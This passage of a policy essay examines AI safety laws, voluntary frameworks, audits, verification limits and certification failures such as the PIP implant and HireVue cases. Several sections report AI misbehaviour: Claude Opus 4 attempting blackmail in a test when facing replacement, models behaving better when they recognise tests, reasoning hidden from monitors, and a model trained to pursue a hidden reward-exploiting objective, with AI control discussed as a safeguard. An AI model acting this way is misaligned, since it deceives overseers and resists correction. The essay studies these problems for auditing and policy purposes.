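| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. It also bars the developer from making materially false statements about whether it follows the framework. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This provides much of the change log that researchers wanted.

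The weakness of this approach is that it gives companies an incentive to promise less, since each additional promise is one they could be penalized for breaking. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework, and a company's lawyers can reduce the legal risk by replacing "will" with "may". The fine is unlikely to outweigh that incentive. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

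The laws clearly add requirements for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute reports, based on OpenAI's reply to its survey, that the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both cut this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets a deadline of between two and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

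The EU code is the only one of the three that normally expects outsiders to evaluate a model. It makes exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or when the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The officials who check compliance see much more in Europe than in California, but the public may see less. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, still has to meet the AI Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

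By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine these companies for only four months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. California's law had been in force for almost a year, and a detailed allegation came in its second month.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging their work), and that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53 as well as its own rules.

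According to Fortune, OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure about the model's autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

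The allegation remains unproven, and OpenAI may well have intended the rule to mean what it says. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether its model met the condition. A framework can restrain a company only if someone outside the company can read it and reach the same conclusion before the model is released. OpenAI concedes in its defence that this framework was not clear enough to allow that.

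### The Paris Call and "where appropriate"

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, so it was not entirely clear who had signed.

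In the declaration, developers commit to support the evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A signer that releases a powerful model no outsider has tested can therefore reply that testing was not appropriate, that the risk was too small, or that its existing practice is to do its own tests. The declaration doesn't name anyone to judge these answers. The word "support" is also loose, since a company could support an evaluation by answering a few emails.

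Developers also commit to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This commitment is firmer because it isn't qualified by "where appropriate", and an inspector could ask to see the mechanism work. But the declaration sets no deadline for it, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement.

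The declaration's loose wording may have been needed to get competitors and governments to sign the same document, and the promised work on common technical standards could fill in the details. Even so, Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### How to word a promise that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The Paris promise on outside testing could be rewritten along these lines:

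| Part of the promise | Wording that outsiders could check | Where they would look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models | Every model that we release under a new name or version number | The company's product announcements |
| What happens | An outside evaluator tests the version we plan to release for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | The evaluator's report |
| Who does it | An organisation that has no financial tie to us except the fee for the test, which we publish | The evaluator's statement of interests |
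| When | The evaluator has at least 20 working days and finishes before release | The dates in the report |
| What the public sees | The evaluator publishes its own summary within 30 days, and we may remove only details that would help an attacker | The evaluator's website, with each removal marked |
| Exceptions | If we release a model without this test, we publish the reason on the same day | The release announcement |
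| Changes | A change to this promise applies only to models released at least 90 days after we announce it | Dated versions of the promise |

The numbers are only examples. The first row is the most useful feature because it ties the promise to the release of a new model, which everyone can see. A promise that covers models "that may pose severe risks" lets the company decide in private whether it applies. If 30 days pass after a release with neither a summary nor a published reason, outsiders can tell without inside knowledge that the company has broken its promise. Under the White House commitments, such silence is not evidence of a broken promise.

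Fewer companies would sign a precisely worded commitment, and those that did could meet its literal terms by choosing a friendly evaluator and easy tests. It is also uncertain whether even good tests can find the dangers. The first row leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't see when the company starts to use them.

Some promises are also unsuitable for public checking, however they are worded. For example, no sensible company will publish a full account of how it protects its model weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine such confidential information and publish their conclusions. They describe four levels of assurance. They consider the lowest level the peak of current practice, and even there auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors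 could rule out serious deception, but the paper doesn't consider the top two levels feasible yet. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. Still, the idea suits weight security well. A company could promise that an auditor will confirm every year that only staff who need access to the weights have it. The public could check that the auditor had published a statement, but would have to trust the auditor that it was accurate.

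## What technical tests can and cannot establish about advanced models

Even after reading all of a company's documents, an auditor still has to check whether the company's claims about its models are true. Tests help more with some claims than with others. Some properties of software are exact enough to prove, but some of the properties people most want in an advanced model are not.

### What a proof can establish

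Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, in a form that a computer can check. It used to be too slow for most software. For example, experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a faster way. In a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code.

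According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software. It uses fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. If a million inputs cause no crash, the programmer has good evidence but no certainty about the next one. Claude turned such tests into proofs that no input could cause a crash, within bounds that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists:

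- the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library;
- the input must be smaller than 64 megabytes;
- the program runs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system.

Within those bounds, the program will exit normally, without crashing, causing a memory-safety error or failing an assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could get the same assurance by testing them one at a time.

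The proofs do not cover other ways of calling the libraries, or a real chip that behaves differently from the model they use. They also don't show that a library does its job. One that decodes photographs could return the wrong picture every time without crashing. But anyone who can read the theorem can see that it rules out crashes but not wrong output.

A proof also removes much of the need to trust whoever wrote it. Anthropic has an interest in good news about Claude, and few people will read 180 million lines of proof, but a sceptic can run the checker and read only the statement of what it checked. Trying to prove something is also useful. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and some libraries needed repairs before the proof could be completed.

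Nobody has written a comparable theorem for "this model has no hidden objectives", meaning goals that the model pursues and conceals. Writing one would require defining an objective in terms of the billions of numbers that make up a model. Using "the model behaves the same whether or not it believes anyone is watching" instead would require definitions of belief and of "the same", since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. A mathematician could state exactly that a model never outputs a particular sentence, but that would leave out nearly everything people worry about. AI that is better at finding proofs will not solve this by itself, because somebody still has to define the property to be proved.

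### What a verifier gets to see

Without a proof, a verifier has to rely on evidence, and companies control most of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, classifies the kinds of access auditors can have.

| Access | What the verifier gets | What the verifier can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs ("black-box") | Replies to the verifier's own prompts | Find bad behaviour that the right prompt brings out |
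| Documents ("outside-the-box") | Information on how the company trained, tested and released the model | Examine the development process and aim tests better |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some of the model's inner workings, such as activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply | Look for signs of something that the reply does not reveal |
| Full internals ("white-box") | The model's weights, activations and the means to retrain it | Attack the model harder, study it more closely, and retrain it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show |

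These kinds of access do not quite form a ranking, because a verifier with the weights but no documents may miss something that a glance at the training data would reveal. Retraining a model also takes time and computing power that a small team may not have. Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a rigorous audit needs access to more than a model's outputs.

A verifier may also see evidence that is withheld from everyone else. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls this a high-access assessment. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers, which is plausible.

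METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than redacting evidence without saying so. However, METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

### The "audit gap" between laws and verifiers

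If a law expects evidence that outsiders cannot obtain, they can't check whether a company's claims are true even when it has filed every form. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, tried to find out how common this is. They listed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and asked two questions about each:

- What level of access does the evidence that the instrument accepts presume?
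- What level do independent verifiers routinely have?

They call the distance between the two the audit gap. For the second question, they consistently used the highest level of access that four leading evaluators (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely had under voluntary agreements with AI companies in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements.

An instrument is green if verifiers have at least the access it presumes. It is amber if they have less but a careful arrangement for sharing more could close the gap, and red if closing the gap would take access that no independent verifier has at scale. By the table in the paper, three instruments are red, 16 are amber, Singapore's AI Verify is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. (The text of the paper mentions four red instruments, apparently because it counts one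 of them twice.)

| Instrument | Access presumed, according to Seth and Sankarapu | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43 | Documents and some internals | Red |
| California's SB 53 | Outputs and documents | Red |
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Documents and full internals | Red |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models | Outputs and documents | Amber |
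| OECD principles | Outputs | Amber |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Outputs | Green and amber |

The colours don't follow from the rule. SB 53 and Article 55 presume the same access, yet one is red and the other amber. The OECD principles are amber but should be green, because they presume only outputs, which every verifier has. The same is true of seven other amber instruments. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have coloured many instruments by what it would take to prove the strongest claim they read into each one, such as the absence of hidden objectives, rather than by the evidence the instrument accepts.

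SB 53 makes developers follow their own safety frameworks, but it does not require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can correctly interpret a system's output. Seth and Sankarapu take this to require insight into the model's internals, but that reading is open to dispute. A recruiter, for example, may only need to know that a score of 70 means a candidate has a 70 percent chance of passing the interview, and how often that estimate is wrong.

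Seth and Sankarapu accept that the coding involves judgement, and that many laws deliberately ask for good processes because nobody can verify the outcome. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the official text. Even so, they describe one of those four, SB 53, as having no civil penalties, although it allows fines. Both work at Lexsi Labs, a company in the field, so they may benefit if regulators demand more technical evidence. The inventory is useful for finding possible verification gaps, but its count of red and amber instruments deserves little weight.

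The more valuable part of the paper is Seth and Sankarapu's distinction between claims that behavioural tests can support, such as limits on bias or the presence of an ability, and claims that something is absent inside the model. AI Verify does well because it mostly makes the first kind of claim. A legislator could use this distinction without agreeing with any of the paper's colour coding, by refusing to accept a good test score as proof that a model isn't deceptive.

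### Why a clean record does not rule out a concealed property

A single test result can establish that a model is capable of a harmful behavior. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 model a fictional job with access to a company's email. The model discovered that an executive was having an affair and that the company was about to replace it, and it attempted blackmail. Researchers could see this behavior without examining the model's internals, but the test did not show how often the model would do the same in a real office.

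Tests provide much weaker evidence that a behavior is absent than that it is present. Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 random conversations and finds no deception. The true rate in conversations like those is probably below about 0.3 percent. A model that has a million such conversations a day could still deceive people in 3,000 of them. Testing more conversations without finding deception would lower that figure, as long as the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

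A model with a hidden objective may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and has a set of tests that never raises a false alarm and would expose such an objective 80 percent of the time if the model did not recognise the tests. If the model never recognises them, a pass should lower the estimate to about 1 percent. If it recognises them nine times out of ten, the tests would expose a hidden objective only 8 percent of the time, and a pass should lower the estimate only to 4.6 percent. If it always recognises them, the estimate should stay at 5 percent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would barely help, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

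This worry is practical as well as logical. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed people or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models could tell tests from real use.

Evaluators have also relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which sometimes reveals a plan that is not visible in the answer. This method may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

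Regulators accept test results for aircraft and medicines, even though nobody can prove that a drug has no undiscovered side effects. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these cases differ from AI because engineers and doctors understand how those products tend to fail, and physics or chemistry limits what the products can do. An even bigger difference is that an advanced model, unlike a drug, may behave better because it is being tested.

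Companies can also try to make a hidden objective less dangerous instead of proving that there isn't one. They might limit what a model can do without approval and have another system monitor it, designing both safeguards on the assumption that the model is untrustworthy. Researchers call this AI control. Companies then need to show that a model with a hidden objective could not do serious damage under these conditions, which is easier to test than whether the model has one. The claim applies only under those conditions, so this approach is poorly suited to a model that thousands of other companies will install in their own ways.

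### The search for a planted objective

A verifier who can see inside a model has more evidence than its behaviour alone. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether such access is enough to uncover a hidden objective.

The researchers deliberately trained the objective into the model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate program that scores answers and sometimes scores them wrongly. The researchers first taught a language model about such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them, so that it pursued high scores at the expense of good answers. The model also exploited errors that the training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific exploits it was trained on.

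Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its internals and training data, while the fourth could only use the model as a customer would. Only the three teams with that access found the objective.

The three successful teams studied the model's internals with interpretability tools, but they also tried unusual prompts and searched the training data. Seth and Sankarapu present the result as evidence for interpretability tools. It is better evidence for access in general, because only one team failed, and that team lacked the training data as well as access to the internals.

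The experiment supports the modest conclusion that skilled people with deep access can find a hidden objective. It does not show how often they would miss one. Because all the teams examined the same model, it also can't show how often they would raise a false alarm about a model that had no hidden objective. An objective acquired by accident might be harder to find than a planted one, since no set of training documents would describe it.

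Seth and Sankarapu cite a more promising result from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a pattern in a model's activations. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. The probes could work as a first filter if people can review all the flagged responses, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a model lied.

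Anthropic's own interpretability team is cautious about such tools. In the team's December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that it used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is credible because Anthropic has invested more in this research than most companies and has good reason to praise it.

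Seth and Sankarapu propose to start with a much narrower claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The company would supply three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects from the model's activations when somebody is asking for such help;
- an experiment that identifies the parts of the model that make it refuse, by interfering with them and watching the refusals drop;
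- a comparison showing that these features appeared during safety training.

An outside verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment, so the company would not have to hand over the weights, and would publish the result whether or not it matched the original. The first two are feasible now for models with about 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest models.

Seth and Sankarapu's proposal is worth trying because three separate lines of evidence are harder to fake than one, although they acknowledge that a company could train a model so that its internals also look right. The proposal would not close the gap they started with, because it excludes any claim that a verifier cannot test on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

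### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Most published evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks should be good at showing that a model has an ability, but only if they have good construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 expert reviewers.

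Reviewers of AI benchmarks found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks set out to measure, which tasks they used and how they scored answers. Many were named for qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" but had no clear or agreed definition of the term. A model may fail a mathematics question because it misread the wording or put the answer in the wrong format, so its score partly reflects reading and formatting, not just mathematics.

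Only about 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model scores 82 percent on 200 questions and another scores 79 percent. If the two results are independent, the difference has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a three-point lead could easily be due to chance. A company could still announce the lead as an improvement, and a regulator with a threshold of 80 percent would approve one model and reject the other.

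Benchmarks can still be informative despite the weaknesses the review describes. A model that scores 5 percent one year and 95 percent the next has almost certainly improved at something, even if the benchmark's name describes that skill badly. The weaknesses matter more when a score is used to support a safety claim. For example, a low score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused to answer, or that the evaluator prompted it poorly. Only the first explanation would reassure someone who expected criminals to steal the model and retrain it.

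Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define what they want to measure, isolate it from other abilities and report uncertainty. A standards committee could turn most of these recommendations into requirements without having to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

### Four levels of assurance

Tests differ so much in strength that readers need to know how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make this clear. The levels describe the audit, not the company's safety, so a company could get a terrible report from an audit at a high level.

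At level 1, the auditor mostly reaches conclusions about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for all developers of models within about a year of the state of the art. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the organisation, including those from models used only internally.

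An auditor would assume less at level 3, and less still at level 4, but neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make them possible.

Even at level 4, an auditor who could rule out serious deception by the company could not rule out deception by the model. The auditor might establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company had disclosed everything it knew and still not know whether its model had a hidden objective, because the company didn't know either. Better access and stricter auditors can reduce uncertainty about whether the company is withholding information, but reducing uncertainty about the model's objectives also requires better science.

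Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion. A conclusion would lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stopped being true, for example because the company had updated the model. This would be a clear improvement on a certificate that stays on a website for years. The scheme would be expensive for companies that change their models every few weeks, so Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly and occasional deep reviews of the rest.

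### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

In late 2026 the leading developers began to argue over perplexity, a measure that could eventually determine how fast AI advances. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies use it to set common limits. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the principle in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his objections.

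The principle is that AI should not become so much more capable than people that people lose control of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants limits on AI capability that loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not propose a number for this limit, say who would check compliance or describe a penalty.

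Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability for each possible next token. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>))<sup>1/N</sup>

Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

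Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it has an exact definition and developers already calculate it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. A limit on perplexity would also account for more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

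Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards reinforcement learning. The proposed measure does not cover this later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 but hardly anything better would also have allowed GPT-5.2. The figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, however, so perplexity reflects some kinds of progress. They may also contain errors, since OpenAI acknowledges that it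 measured them on a small amount of text.

A company that wanted to stay within the limit would want a bad score. It could game the test by leaving certain kinds of text out of pretraining and teaching the same material later. Even if every company were honest, their scores would be hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz notes, they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 600. If one company divides the passage into 300 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7. If the other divides it into 200, its loss per token is 3 and its perplexity is about 20. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use and ensure that no model had seen it in training.

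These objections are strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as combining loss with other measurements, and he responded to it by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. To check either company's figures, an outsider would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, not the version customers use.

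## When a certificate or audit fails: case reports and court rulings

No court has decided whether someone hurt by a product certified under the AI Act can claim against the certifier, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started. The closest precedent concerns breast implants, which the EU regulated through the same kind of system, with notified bodies and CE marks.

Well-known cases can't show how often certificates and audits fail. Courts and reporters focus on serious failures and rarely discuss certificates that turned out to be accurate, while other failures never come to light. The well-known cases could therefore make certificates and audits look either less or more reliable than they are.

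### How 13 checks missed the wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it certified the implants' design, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*, TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and never recorded a breach of the rules.

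From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a different, unapproved gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. The implants were liable to rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. About 30,000 French women had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019, as Euronews (2021) reported. PIP could no longer pay for the harm it had caused, and many of the women sued TÜV.

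TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) maintains that the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. The criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud. PIP's staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from PIP's database and hid the gel whenever they learned that an audit was coming.

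But they did not falsify the records of the approved gel. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes what those records contained. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors visited that November and checked the purchasing department. Comparing the two figures would have given them good reason to return unannounced or to ask Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

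TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it looks in hindsight, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how many implants needed it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. But PIP bought none of the gel, which makes this defence much less convincing than it would be if the company had bought 10 percent too little.

### What the courts decided about notified bodies

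Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have noticed the fraud if it had inspected delivery notes and invoices. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required of a notified body. The answer, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), had three parts:

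- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- Notified bodies are there to protect the people who end up using the devices, but national law determines whether those people can claim damages from them.

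So a certifier doesn't have to look for fraud, but it can't ignore signs of it. That left open whether an anomaly counts as a sign if the auditors checked the records and didn't notice it. TÜV argued that only facts it actually knew about could oblige it to investigate further. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault, because the mismatch was an obvious anomaly in records that the auditors acknowledged checking.

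Together, the two rulings might lead a cautious certifier to read fewer of a company's business records, since it has no general duty to read them but may be liable if it reads them carelessly. TÜV would have had trouble defending this in PIP's case, because its own auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

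A commercial court in Toulon, France, held TÜV liable in 2013, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay damages they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018, relying on a statement by TÜV's French subcontractor that it had checked PIP's raw material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019).

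Two appeal courts then found against TÜV in 2021, but they disagreed about which implants it was responsible for. The court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud had begun. The court in Paris dismissed claims for implants made before September 2006. In May 2023, 13 years after the inspectors had found the gel, the Cour de cassation rejected both dates. It confirmed that TÜV was at fault and sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon, whose decision the parties could appeal again.

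Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women won between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, with an average of €16,555, in a ruling three months before that decision. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) admitted 13,456 claimants but rejected 6,205 because they had not proved that they had received the certified model. Women could therefore lose solely because they no longer had the paperwork from an operation years earlier, whatever TÜV had done wrong. In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), a second ruling from the same day, the judges favoured claimants by accepting anxiety as a form of harm and allowing claims from women outside the EU.

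### How far the comparison with AI goes

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* examines what the Schmitt judgment means for EU certification generally, and much of its analysis would carry over to the AI Act. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which reviews a quality system and a technical file. PIP's method would also work for software. A provider could have one version of a face-recognition model assessed and sell another, or could describe a large, varied training set and use a smaller one. As with PIP's missing gel, the evidence might be in the purchase records, such as an invoice for 200,000 labelled photographs at a company that says it trained its model on two million.

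Under the AI Act, a notified body will be able to get access to the provider's training and test data, and will have to run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model itself. EU lawmakers tightened the rules for medical devices after the PIP scandal, and notified bodies now have to make unannounced visits to manufacturers.

The comparison with PIP is weakest for the uses that the AI Act leaves to self-assessment. A rejected applicant who wants to sue over CV-sorting software will usually find that no notified body examined it, so there is no solvent certifier to claim against if the provider goes bankrupt. PIP's failure was also much easier to identify, because a laboratory could test whether the gel was the approved one, whereas two careful assessors could disagree about whether human oversight is "effective". And PIP committed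 fraud, while an honest AI provider could still not know what its model will do.

### The HireVue audit and the press release about it

The HireVue dispute was about whether the company had overstated what an audit had shown. Nobody went to prison, and no court found that the company's software was biased.

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants through video interviews and games. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission (*In re HireVue*). EPIC accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices, and cited its failure to meet the OECD's AI principles. Those principles aren't binding, so EPIC needed consumer protection law to make that failure something the FTC could act on.

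HireVue then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), whose founder, Cathy O'Neil, had written a well-known book on harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) clearly describes the audit, which covered one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments, hiring people early in their careers. The software scored each applicant on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA read HireVue's documentation, interviewed staff and outsiders, including groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and agreed on a list of improvements.

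In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its auditor, ORCAA, had written that. But the announcement also called the case ORCAA had examined "a representative use case", and ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales or performance reviews. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's account of which improvements it had made.

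Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* makes the harshest criticism. It faults ORCAA's audit of HireVue for relying on documents without analysing the company's data or testing its models, and accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the result and putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Brookings argues that if the field had clear standards, ORCAA's work might count as a case study rather than an audit. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits reduce bias or are "simply good PR".

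Brookings is right about the announcement but slightly too harsh on the audit. ORCAA had urged HireVue to pick a challenging case because hard cases are more informative, and a case chosen for that reason is bound to be unrepresentative. The conversations also revealed a problem with HireVue's software. It set aside about 5 percent of videos for a human to score, and it did so more often for some ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know."

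HireVue solved this by letting the algorithm score the short answers too. This closed the gap in how often people went to a human reviewer, but it doesn't show whether those candidates now get fair scores. ORCAA's accuracy check has a similar limit. ORCAA tested whether the software predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, so software that copied a reviewer's dislike of certain accents could have done well. HireVue's study of accents was still in progress.

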